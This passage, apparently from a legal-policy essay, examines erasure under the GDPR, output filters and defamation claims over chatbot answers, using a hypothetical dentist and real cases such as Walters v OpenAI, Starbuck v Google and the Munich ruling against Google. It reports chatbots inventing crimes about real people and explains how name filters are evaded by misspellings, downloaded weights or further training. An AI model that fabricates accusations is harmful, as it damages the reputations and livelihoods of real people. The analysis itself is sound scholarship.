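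Germany's data protection authorities took a stricter view in their joint guidance on AI of May 2024, writing that filtering a model's output does not generally amount to erasure under Article 17, because the model may still hold the data that led to the output. They accepted that filters can help protect people from particular answers. Hamburg's discussion paper, published two months later, would have made filters far more important, since it denied that the model held personal data at all. *Ghosts in the algorithm* welcomed the shift in focus to outputs, but the Hamburg authority has since deferred to the EDPB's opinion.

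In the United Kingdom, the ICO has focused on how accurate an output needs to be for its purpose and on what users are told about its reliability. It also raised the question of filters in its consultation on generative AI. The law firm Cripps responded that filters can help a company respect people's rights, but that it had found no evidence that they were enough on their own. The firm's opinion does not bind the ICO.

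The Irish authority matters most in practice because it supervises OpenAI, Google and Meta for the whole EU. Its September report on AI covers voluntary discussions with companies, usually before a product launch, rather than formal investigations. The Data Protection Commission (2026) says it discussed about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 and made recommendations in most of these discussions. It claims improvements in legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. The report has no chapter on erasure, which fits an approach that concentrates on what companies collect and what they tell people.

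The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* lists output filters, along with de-identification and the filtering of datasets, among the measures Meta had updated to protect people. It does not rule that a filter satisfies an erasure request. The Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, is also about training. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, and the Commission obtained commitments that they would not.

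CNIL allows a company to answer an erasure request with a filter in some circumstances, the German authorities do not generally regard a filter as erasure, and the Irish authority has treated it as a safeguard. Filtering is better described as restriction under Article 18 of the GDPR, whose recitals mention making data unavailable to users as one way to restrict them. China's rule for data that are technically hard to delete is similar. Lindqvist asked for erasure, but a filter on outputs about her bankruptcy looks like restriction.

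### Keeping a name in order to block it

A company that must never mention Lindqvist has to keep a record of the name, which is probably lawful. The EDPB recommends a similar record for back-ups. CNIL requires companies to keep any blacklist secure and to use the extra information people supply only for handling their requests.

The amount of information in the record is a more serious problem. If the list contains only "Marta Lindqvist", the filter has to block everything about her, including her profession and the address of her surgery. A narrower filter that blocks only the bankruptcy needs an entry such as "Marta Lindqvist, bankruptcy". The company would then hold the fact she wanted erased in a short, searchable file. If leaked, that file could be more dangerous than the model's weights.

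Engineers can store a hash instead of the name itself, a code computed from the name that cannot simply be converted back. But anyone who obtains the list could compute the hashes of likely names and look for matches. A hash also changes completely if one letter of the name changes, so the filter would miss every misspelling.

The block can reveal who is on the list even if the list never leaks. CNIL warns that a blacklist may change a system's outputs in ways that let someone work out who has objected. In 2024 users found several blocked names within days and began guessing why each was blocked. Mind Matters noted that the people included a board member of Italy's data protection authority and a scholar who had spoken about the right to be forgotten, and thought each might have requested some restriction. An error message that appears only for people on a list invites such guesses. The company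 would do better to have its chatbot say that it has no information, as it does for any unknown person.

For these reasons CNIL prefers general rules to blacklists. If a system's purpose is not to produce personal data, CNIL suggests using software that recognises names and other personal details in a draft answer and replaces them. This would suit a tool that summarises customer complaints, but it would achieve little when someone asks a general chatbot who Marta Lindqvist is. If the software changed "Marta Lindqvist is a convicted fraudster" to "This person is a convicted fraudster", the user would still know who was meant because they had just typed her name.

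### Namesakes and misspellings

A filter that matches a name affects everyone who has it. Kowatek pointed out in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. A physiotherapist in Gothenburg who happened to be called Marta Lindqvist could not ask the chatbot to improve her website, although she never asked for any data to be removed and the company may not know that she exists.

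The filter can also let through answers about the person it is meant to protect. An exact match for "Marta Lindqvist" misses "Marta Lindquist", "Dr M. Lindqvist", the same name in Cyrillic letters, and "the dentist on Station Road who went bankrupt". Such a filter would not meet CNIL's condition that users cannot circumvent it.

A company could use a second AI model to judge whether an answer is about the dentist, whatever words it contains. That would catch more variants but also block more answers about other people. Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 questions a day about people with this or a similar name, and 20 of them concern the dentist. If the second model catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will correctly block 19 answers and wrongly block about 100, so about five in six blocked answers will be about somebody else. The company can reduce these errors by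 giving the second model Lindqvist's town, age and profession, but then it has to keep those details too.

Blocking a name can also stop a chatbot from processing web pages that contain it. Kowatek noted that a website owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing that page. If Lindqvist's name were blocked, a patient who asked for a summary of the dental surgeries in her town might get no answer because one page mentions Lindqvist.

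### Models that anyone can download

A filter usually runs on the company's servers, outside the model, so it offers no protection if the company publishes the weights, as Meta does with some of its models. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computer without the filter and ask about Lindqvist. CNIL expects a provider to make sure that the businesses using its model apply the necessary filters, and suggests contracts that require them to use the latest version. It also wants companies to encourage recipients of older versions to delete them. A contract can bind a business customer, but encouragement can't ensure that thousands of strangers delete their copies.

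Refusals trained into the weights remain when the model is copied, so they offer slightly more protection than a separate filter. But anyone able to train the model further can remove them, and the model may then output personal data that is still in its weights. If a company intends to publish a model, removing personal data before release matters much more than anything it can do afterwards.

### True information about public figures

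OpenAI's procedure involves asking about a person's role in public life and whether the information helps users evaluate their conduct, which reflects Article 17's exception for freedom of expression. A minister, for example, could not expect OpenAI to remove a true report of his bribery conviction just because it embarrassed him.

A block on his name would remove it anyway, along with his voting record and everything else about him. In 2024 ChatGPT users lost access to information about two prominent legal commentators and an official of a data protection authority. If ChatGPT produced false claims about them, there was good reason to block those claims, but no comparable reason to block facts such as where Zittrain, one of the commentators, teaches.

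After *TU and RE v Google*, a company has no similar free-expression reason to keep manifestly false claims. It therefore has to separate true statements about a public figure from false ones, which it cannot do by filtering a list of names.

Private companies also make most of these decisions, usually without hearing from anyone who wants the information to stay. The applicant has a reason to complain if OpenAI refuses, while users who lose an answer may never notice, so a cautious company has some incentive to remove too much. Ryan (2026) notes in *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* that complaints to the Irish authority rose by 45% in 2025, so complaining to the regulator may also be slow.

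### Answering only from sources

The company could stop its chatbot from answering questions about people from the model's memory, instead of blocking a name. When a user asked about Lindqvist, the software would search for pages about her, and the model would write an answer from those pages. A further check would delete any statement that its source didn't support. If nothing remained, the chatbot would reply that it had no information.

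In Lindqvist's case, the official register of dentists would support the statement that she is a dentist in her town. No page would support the claims that she is a physiotherapist or a convicted fraudster, so the check would remove them. Users could still learn of the minister's conviction from news reports. The physiotherapist in Gothenburg could use the chatbot normally, and it might describe both women if the sources made clear that they were different people.

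The search might also find the bankruptcy notice. The company would then need to leave that page out of searches for her name, much as a search engine delists a result. It would still have to keep a list, but of web addresses instead of facts, and the chatbot could still use the page to answer other questions. OpenAI already asks applicants for the addresses of pages that ChatGPT cited. CNIL considers it technically possible for people to exercise their rights over documents connected to a model, and directs them to whoever added the documents. That may be a business using the chatbot rather than the company that trained it.

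Fan and colleagues found that searching does not by itself make an answer reliable, so the separate check is essential. But the check would not detect a false statement printed in a newspaper, and it could pass an answer that attributed one Marta Lindqvist's conviction to another person with the same name. A court record containing only a name should therefore not be enough to support an accusation unless another detail, such as a date of birth or an address, confirms who it is about.

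The check also adds delay and expense to every question about a person, and it would block some harmless answers because no suitable page exists. A blanket block is simpler and may be justified for a few days while the company investigates a dangerous accusation, or for longer if someone faces threats and any answer could help to locate them. For most people, limiting answers to sources would do more to meet the accuracy duty and cause less damage to others. It would leave any trace of the bankruptcy in the weights, so the company would still have to erase that trace or justify its refusal to retrain.

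## Can the person sue for defamation over what the model invents?

Keeping a false accusation out of future answers doesn't undo the harm done when patients read it. Marta Lindqvist would need compensation for that harm, and defamation law is the traditional way to get it. In some countries, a court can also order that the accusation not be repeated. The rules vary by country and, in the United States, by state within the limits of the First Amendment. A claim usually requires a false and damaging statement of fact about an identifiable person, communicated to someone else, along with harm and, where the law demands it, fault.

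### How the elements fit a generated answer

Erasure can create a defamation claim. While the model correctly reports that Lindqvist went bankrupt, she is unlikely to win a defamation suit over it, because truth is normally a defence. If the company removes the bankruptcy data and the model then invents a fraud conviction, the company loses that defence.

To be defamatory, a statement must make people think worse of the person, and a reasonable reader must take it as fact. The American think tank AEI gives the example of the preacher Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim over an obscene magazine parody because no reasonable reader would have believed it. A chatbot's short biography of a dentist is not obviously a joke, but AI companies argue that they warn readers not to take any answer as fact.

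She is usually easy to identify, since a name, a profession and a town are enough. It doesn't matter if the model took the conviction from a page about another woman. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on an American law blog, mentions an earlier suit, *Battle v. Microsoft*, over output that merged documents about two people with similar names.

The next element is publication, which means only that someone other than the victim received the statement. A person who finds an accusation by asking a chatbot about himself, as Holmen did, can't sue unless someone else has also read it. Lindqvist would probably need the patient who saw the accusation as a witness, because a chatbot's answer, unlike an archived newspaper article, may exist only in that patient's chat history, and the same question may get a different answer tomorrow.

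The rules on fault and harm vary most between countries. In the United States, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person such as Lindqvist generally has to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. But if the statement concerns a matter of public interest, negligence entitles her only to compensation for actual injury under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). To get presumed or punitive damages, she would also have to prove actual malice.

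### Walters v OpenAI

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary, according to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), an account of the case by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the same document. It replied that it could not open links, but after several more attempts it produced a summary in which the foundation accused its treasurer, Mark Walters, of embezzlement.

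*AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of AI defamation disputes by 報新聞, notes that Walters is a radio host who had never been the foundation's treasurer, and that the real complaint contained no such allegation. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board and had its press release, worked out within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case on the existing evidence without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three reasons for the decision, each sufficient on its own.

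Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of "actual facts". Riehl had received messages from ChatGPT that it could not open the link and that its knowledge cutoff was before the lawsuit began. OpenAI's terms of use and other notices warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, and he did not believe this output. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) had called the information "obviously erroneous".

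This reasoning combines general warnings, which every user gets, with specific ones that only Riehl got, and with his own knowledge of the lawsuit. A patient who asks about Lindqvist would see only the general warning. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observes that if that warning alone defeats a claim, this whole type of litigation is over. The Georgia ruling doesn't go that far, because Cason had much more than a disclaimer to consider.

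To prove negligence, Walters had to show that OpenAI had not done what a reasonable publisher with the usual skill and experience would have done in its position. He offered no evidence of what that was, and he did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing errors. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would produce falsehoods. Cason rejected this as strict liability, since no amount of care would then protect a developer. She also held that Walters was a public figure on gun rights and had not shown actual malice.

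Goldman sees a problem with the industry standard because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets it and will nearly always meet it, while a smaller developer may not.

The last reason was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him, and he could not get punitive damages because Georgia law required him to ask for a correction first and he hadn't. 報新聞 found no report of an appeal by 15 November 2026. The decision is a trial court's and binds no other court. A private plaintiff who had lost patients and brought an expert witness would present a very different case.

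### Plaintiffs with better evidence

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, resembles that plaintiff. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts, and former customers said Google searches had led them to believe the state's attorney general had sued the company, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River alleges in its complaint that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, cited several sources for the claim and that none of them contained it. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the claims, even though Wolf River's chief executive assured him they were false.

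The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers this case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of financial loss. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated total damages of $110 million to $210 million. So far the courts have decided only where the case will be heard. A federal judge sent it back to a Minnesota state court on 9 January 2026 because Google had missed a deadline, and 報新聞 found no ruling on the merits by mid-November.

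The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had linked him to the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. They settled that August for an undisclosed sum, so the case set no precedent, and he became an adviser to Meta on political bias and hallucinations. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware over 22 outputs that accused him, among other things, of sexual assault and of shooting a man in the leg.

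In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused on 24 July to dismiss that claim, but did not decide whether Google was liable. At this stage a Delaware court asks only whether the plaintiff's allegations could possibly succeed, and Google had conceded for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory. Adams also rejected Google's reliance on *Walters* to get the case dismissed. The Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence about the warnings and the reader, while Adams had no evidence of which disclaimers anyone had seen. Delaware law also does not require the reader to have believed the statement.

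Some of Starbuck's allegations are shaky. He relies on one Google AI output that put the number of users who had received falsehoods about him at 2,843,917, and another that attributed to the AI a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Both are quite likely inventions themselves, since a language model doesn't normally have access to usage records or its makers' intentions. Adams called the bias theory "sensational" but let it proceed until the parties had exchanged evidence. Volokh and Bambauer describe Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive in *Can AI Libel You*, and a federal court might have been less patient.

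Starbuck's complaints to Google are better evidence. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 outputs came after those letters. At trial he will have to show that the specific people at Google responsible for the output had the necessary knowledge. Adams assumed for now that the letters reached them.

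James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois because its AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In January 2026 Google argued that its disclaimers keep ordinary users from taking the Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). The judge let part of the case proceed in September and treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed question of fact, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Bot Mutiny, a small news site, seems to be the main public source on the ruling. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that Google apologised to him privately in 2025 but that new falsehoods kept appearing until late September 2026.

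Sergii Grybniak brought two more suits, against Google and X, over exaggeration in AI outputs. American regulators had accused him of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens, and he settled without admitting it. The outputs stated that a court had found him responsible for fraud. He too alleges that the outputs continued after he complained. The Volokh Conspiracy counts these as the eighth and ninth American AI libel claims, and notes that newspapers often face claims over this kind of exaggeration.

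### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects American websites from liability as publishers of information "provided by another information content provider", so people generally cannot sue Facebook over a user's post. The protection does not cover content that a company itself created or developed, even in part.

When a model invents a conviction for Lindqvist, it is hard to identify another provider that supplied the accusation, as Section 230 immunity requires. The user typed only her name, and no web page contains the accusation. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) thought the immunity would "almost certainly" not extend to AI-generated content, and noted that the chatbot company Character.AI had not claimed it in a case it was defending. Google's motion to dismiss Starbuck's claim did not rely on it either. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* states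 that no court has explicitly extended Section 230 to generated output.

Two rulings from March 2026 support this reading, though neither is a defamation case. Investors who had lost money in a share scam sued Meta over the advertisements that drew them in. In *Bouck*, they alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text, and the judge refused Meta immunity under Section 230. In *Suddeth*, decided the same day, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements, and the judge granted immunity. Goldman (2026) suggests in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that one could read *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 covers verbatim copying but not newly created output. In June the judge dismissed *Bouck* anyway, because federal securities law displaced the investors' claims.

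No appeal court has settled the question for chatbots. It will be harder to decide when a model searches the web and paraphrases what it finds. If a chatbot repeats a false sentence from a blog word for word, the company has a fair argument that the blogger provided it. Grybniak's cases fall between invention and word-for-word repetition, because the outputs summarised real documents and allegedly got them wrong.

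### Injunctions without fault in Germany

German courts have moved faster, mainly because plaintiffs there often seek an injunction rather than money. An injunction concerns future statements, so the plaintiff need not prove fault. If the defendant has published an unlawful statement once, the court presumes that the defendant may do so again. Deleting the statement is not normally enough to rebut that presumption, so the defendant has to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition.

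The regional court in Kiel applied these rules to an automated system in February 2024 (case 6 O 151/23). A business-information website collected notices from public registers and used software to match them to companies. It wrongly showed a healthy company as facing deletion from the register for lack of assets. The operator argued that the process was automatic, but the court held the operator directly responsible because it had chosen to publish information that way. The software was not a language model, but it attached another firm's financial failure to the plaintiff's name, which is close to what might happen to Lindqvist.

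In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction against xAI (case 324 O 461/25). xAI's chatbot Grok had posted on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money, but Campact says it is funded by donations. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it through Grok's account. Receiving public funding is not a crime, so German law evidently protects people against falsehoods less serious than an accusation of fraud, at least if they damage an organisation's standing. Grok had posted the claim publicly, which made publication and proof simpler than they would have been for a private chat.

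The regional court in Munich went further on 28 May 2026. Two publishing companies, Verlagshaus24 and GeraMond, complained about Google's results for searches combining their names with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview described the company as known for dubious business practices. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* explains that the summary had confused the publishers with other firms. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports that the court held Google directly liable and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

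Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for the broadcaster DW that the court disagreed because the Overview was a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. This is nearly the opposite of the approach in *Walters*, although in that case Riehl had received several signs that the output was unreliable. Google said it would appeal, and UTS (2026), a comment from an Australian university, describes the injunction as temporary.

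Germany's Federal Court of Justice was more lenient toward Google in a 2013 case about autocomplete suggestions that linked a businessman's name with "fraud" and "Scientology". It held that Google did not have to check suggestions in advance, but became liable once it knew of a violation and failed to act. Under the Kiel and Munich approach, the company is liable from the first false answer, even if the person had not complained. An AI company will try to persuade higher courts to return to the 2013 rule. It would have to explain why whole sentences its model generated should be treated the same as search terms that other users had typed.

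An injunction also covers statements that are the same in substance, which matters because a model rarely repeats itself exactly. If a court forbids the claim that Lindqvist was convicted of fraud, "a court found her guilty of swindling patients" would violate the order, but an accusation of tax evasion might not. The CJEU drew a similar line in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019) for websites that host other people's posts. National courts may order a host to remove equivalent content, but not if that would require it to assess each post independently. Given the reasoning in *Russmedia* and the Munich case, an AI company would struggle to argue that it merely hosts its model's answers.

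A German court can fine a company for breaking an injunction only if the company was at fault. An AI company that had installed and tested a reasonable safeguard might therefore escape a fine if one odd paraphrase got through.

### England, Ireland and Australia

The traditional common law did not require fault for defamation. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had printed a comic story about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones misbehaving in Dieppe. The writer had apparently made him up. A real barrister called Artemus Jones sued, and the House of Lords upheld his damages because reasonable readers had taken the story to be about him. An English lawyer acting for Lindqvist would cite this case early.

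The Defamation Act 2013 made defamation harder to prove in England and Wales. A statement is now defamatory only if it has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to the person's reputation. A model's false claim that someone has a criminal conviction would probably meet this test if hundreds of users saw it, but probably not if the only reader was a patient who didn't believe it.

A company could also use the old argument that nobody publishes what a machine assembles. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), the High Court in London held that Google had not published a search snippet containing the word "scam", because no human at Google had chosen the words. That case is a doubtful precedent for invented answers, because Google took the snippet's words from a third party's web page, while an invented answer has no other author. In *Tamiz v Google* (2013), the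 Court of Appeal accepted that Google might become a publisher of blog comments if it left them up after a complaint.

Australian courts have also given weight to complaints. In *Google v Duffy* (2017), the Full Court of South Australia's Supreme Court held Google liable for search extracts that it had failed to remove within a reasonable time after a researcher complained. In the best-known Australian dispute about a chatbot, ChatGPT generated a false claim that Brian Hood, a mayor in Victoria, had gone to prison over a bribery scandal in which he was the whistleblower. In 2023 his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct this, but according to 報新聞 he did not sue in the end.

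In Ireland, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft in 2024 after its MSN site showed his photograph with a story about another broadcaster's trial. His claim is about automated selection of news and pictures, so it would apply to chatbot output only by analogy.

### Notice of what?

In many of these cases, the plaintiff's best evidence is a complaint the company ignored. An erasure request is also a letter to the company about a named person, so Lindqvist might hope to use it the same way.

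If she asked only for the removal of her bankruptcy, her request probably doesn't put the company on notice of the fraud accusation. She told the company that it held a true fact she wanted removed. The accusation did not yet exist, so nobody had flagged it and the company could not have corrected it. By contrast, Starbuck, Keene and Grybniak all complained of falsehoods.

A complaint about one falsehood can count against a company when its model later produces a different one. Keene first objected to an output saying he had been sentenced to life for murder, and his amended complaint adds later outputs that called him a gun dealer and a drug "kingpin". Starbuck's earliest complaints concerned an older chatbot, Bard, and statements he is not suing over. Adams declined to disregard those complaints, partly because Google had merged Bard into its successor, Gemini. PPC Land's *Munich court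 holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search made after the publishers formally warned Google returned much the same answer. A company that learns its model invents crimes about a particular person should expect it to invent more.

It is harder to say whether the harm to Lindqvist is foreseeable when a company has received no complaint about a false statement but knows that its unlearning method tends to produce models that make things up.

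The company can reasonably argue that it was not negligent. Cason held that knowing a model can make mistakes is not negligence, and knowing that it tends to fabricate after unlearning is just a more specific version of that knowledge. Most inventions would be harmless, such as a wrong job or a wrong town. The published tests used small models and questions about biology or fictitious authors, so they don't measure how often models make false accusations against real people. A model never trained on her bankruptcy notice might have guessed too. The company also removed the bankruptcy information because the law required it to, and it seems unfair to hold it liable for complying.

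But negligence has never required a defendant to foresee the exact accident. A driver who speeds past a school is negligent even though he doesn't know which child he might hit. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has removed data about 10,000 people, users ask about each of them 50 times a year, and one answer in 1,000 falsely accuses the person of a crime. That makes about 500 false accusations a year, and each person has about a 5% chance of at least one, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049. The company can therefore be nearly certain that its model will falsely accuse somebody, even though it can't tell whom.

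The company also knows who is at risk, because it keeps a list of erasure requests. Walters, by contrast, could have been any of millions of people whose names might come up. The company has already changed the model for the people on its list, and it can test the model's output about them before release. It can also choose between unlearning methods, some of which make a model abstain far more often than others. Walters lost on negligence because he had no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done, and research on unlearning could give a later plaintiff some of that evidence.

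Article 17 required the company to erase the data about her bankruptcy, but not to choose a method that leads the model to invent facts in its place, or to let the chatbot answer questions about her afterwards. This weakens the objection that the company only obeyed the law.

A known tendency should be enough to get a negligence claim to trial if the company had measured it, or had read the research and chosen the riskier method without a good reason. It is probably not enough for actual malice. Lindqvist's lawyer could argue that if a model has no information about a private person, almost any conviction it attributes to her will be false, and that the company knew this. But actual malice depends on what responsible people knew about the statement in question. The relevant knowledge is the company's, not the AI's (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), and nobody at the company had seen this answer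 before the patient did.

Lindqvist can improve her position when she writes her request. She can state that she is a practising dentist with no criminal record, enclose proof, and ask the company not to replace the bankruptcy with anything false. If the model later invented a conviction, its output would contradict a document already in the company's files. However, she would have to give more personal data to a company that she wants to hold less of it.

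### Damages under the GDPR

In the EU she can also seek compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers material and non-material damage caused by an infringement of the regulation. The CJEU held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a claimant must prove damage and show that the infringement caused it, but that the damage need not reach any particular level of seriousness.

The CJEU has read Article 82 of the GDPR as presuming that the controller was at fault, so the company must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. It would have to show that it took the steps the accuracy principle requires, which is hard if it knew that its method produced invented statements. In principle, a person might have a claim even if only she saw a false accusation, based on her fear that others would see it, but she would have to prove that the fear was real and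 had consequences for her.

The leading case on such feelings is *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23), which the CJEU decided on 4 September 2025. A man applied for a job at a German bank through an online career network. A bank employee sent a message meant for him, about his salary expectations, to someone else who knew him. The applicant asked for damages and an order that the bank not do it again.

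The Court held that non-material damage can include negative feelings such as fear or annoyance, if the person shows that they have these feelings and that the infringement caused them. The seriousness of the controller's fault does not affect the amount of compensation, because Article 82 is meant to compensate for the damage, not to punish the controller. A court cannot reduce the amount because the person has also obtained an injunction.

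The ruling was less helpful on the injunction, because the GDPR does not give someone who isn't asking for erasure a right to a preventive order against future unlawful processing. Member states may provide one under their own law. Lindqvist can therefore use the GDPR to have a false answer erased, but she would probably need a national rule like Germany's to prevent another.

Awards under Article 82 can be small. In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for loss of control over data alone. A false claim that she was convicted of a crime is far more serious, and income lost because patients left would count as material damage. But she would still have to show that the model's answer caused the loss.

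### Remedies for the physiotherapist and the fraudster

| Route | (b) She is a physiotherapist in another city | (c) She was convicted of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| US defamation | Probably none, because the answer does not harm her reputation | Possible if a patient read it and she can prove negligence; disclaimers will be the main defence |
| German injunction | Doubtful, unless she shows that the error damages her practice | Strong, without proof of fault |
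| Defamation in England | Very unlikely to meet the serious-harm test | Strong if several people read it, uncertain if only one did |
| Article 82 GDPR | Available if the inaccuracy breached the GDPR and caused lost income or real distress | Available on the same terms, and the damage is easier to prove |

Answer (b) can be defamatory in unusual circumstances, such as when a patient who knows that Lindqvist fills teeth reads that she trained only as a physiotherapist and concludes that she practises without a licence. Where the answer doesn't carry that implication, she could use laws that protect people's livelihoods. Section 824 of the German Civil Code covers false statements of fact that endanger someone's credit or professional prospects, and applies if the speaker should have known they were false. English law has the tort of malicious falsehood, but she would have to prove malice,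 which is about as hard with a chatbot as proving actual malice is in America.

For most wrong job titles, Article 82 is therefore the more promising claim. Evidence is hard to get, though, because a patient who reads that a dentist has moved to another city will book with someone else and is unlikely to tell the first dentist why.

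## What should the law require of outputs, and how could it be tested?

A lawsuit can compensate Marta Lindqvist only after someone has read a false answer about her. A rule on what a chatbot may output about her would apply sooner, if companies could follow it and an auditor could check it. Regulators, companies and researchers have proposed or implied five such standards, three of which would sometimes allow the answer that she was convicted of fraud.

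### Five possible standards

The easiest standard to meet is that the model no longer reproduces the removed data. OpenAI promises roughly this for ChatGPT's responses in its removal procedure. The standard keeps Lindqvist's bankruptcy private, while the public loses one fact and the provider makes a narrow change. But it doesn't cover what the model outputs instead. The physiotherapist answer passes, and so does the fraud accusation unless it hints at the bankruptcy.

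Most unlearning researchers want the model to behave like the retrained reference. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) call this reference the ideal in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, but use it only for evaluation. The EDPB's draft test for anonymity similarly compares training with and without a person's data. This standard catches false answers that hint at the truth, but it would be a strange rule for outputs. If the retrained reference, which never saw the notice, accused Lindqvist of fraud in one answer out of fifty, the unlearned model would be allowed to do the same. A model that always abstained would fail, because the reference sometimes guesses.

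A third option is to require that models reliably decline to answer about the removed information. Gu and colleagues come closest to proposing this, since they count both fabricated substitutes and unstable refusals as failures. Magnussen and Böhme want models to prioritize accuracy more for personal data than for other data, and to refuse when uncertain. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) suggests triggering such refusals with a measure of the knowledge that the original and unlearned models still share.

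Abstention protects Lindqvist and the person asking, but the public loses some correct answers, and the provider has to ensure that the model keeps refusing in a longer conversation. The rule's scope is also awkward, because if Lindqvist asked only for the removal of her bankruptcy, her profession would fall outside it. The rule then wouldn't cover the physiotherapist answer, even if the unlearning had caused it.

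The law could instead limit the model to facts supported by a source it can cite. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a milder version, which also lets companies mark a statement as unsupported. The strict version excludes both false answers about Lindqvist, but it makes answers slower and more expensive, and the public learns less about people with no suitable page to cite. It also doesn't achieve erasure by itself, because the model could still report the bankruptcy by citing the official notice.

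The most restrictive standard requires the system to output nothing about the person. A literal reading of Lindqvist's right to object leads to this standard, and Microsoft has applied it in Copilot. According to Magnussen and Böhme, Microsoft responded to Martin Bernklau's case with a filter that completely blocked his name. That stopped the false accusations, but he is a journalist, and readers or employers who rely on a chatbot may no longer find his work. A dentist could lose patients in the same way. The public also loses every true fact the system would have given about the person, and a name filter may block information about others with the same name.

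| Standard | The true bankruptcy | (a) No information | (b) Physiotherapist | (c) Convicted of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reproduction | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes unless it hints at the bankruptcy |
| Same behaviour as the retrained reference | Fails if more frequent than in the reference | Passes only if the reference abstains as often | Passes if the reference gives it as often | Passes if the reference gives it as often |
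| Abstention on the removed matter | Fails | Passes if it survives a follow-up | Not covered by a narrow request | Fails if it takes the place of the bankruptcy |
| Sourced facts only | Passes if the search finds the notice | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Nothing about her | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The best rule would combine two of these. The system must not reproduce the removed data, whether from its weights or from a search, and it must not make any other factual statement about a private person without a source. It should say nothing at all about people who request this, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner, but a company shouldn't impose that silence on a person who only wanted an error corrected.

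### Questions for an audit

An auditor could test this rule mostly by asking the model questions. CNIL recommends that developers of generative AI have an internal procedure for querying the model with carefully selected prompts when someone exercises their rights. The EDPB suggests letting people report memorised data and explain how to reproduce it, which would give the auditor some initial prompts.

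For Lindqvist, the auditor might write 12 questions. Some would be direct, such as "When did Marta Lindqvist go bankrupt?", and others open, such as "Who is Marta Lindqvist?" Indirect ones could ask which dentists in her town have had money troubles, without naming her, or request a short reference for a landlord. One prompt could give the opening words of the official notice and ask the model to continue, a technique CNIL suggests for articles and biographies. Five wordings of each question in each of five languages would give 12 × 5 × 5 = 300 prompts.

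Whenever the chatbot abstains, the auditor asks whether it is sure, as Gu and colleagues did. An abstention counts only if it survives.

The tester runs each prompt once with web search and any document collection off, and once with them on. CNIL warns that people may blame a model for data that another part of the system supplied. If the bankruptcy appears only with search on, unlearning won't help, and the company should keep the notice out of searches for her name.

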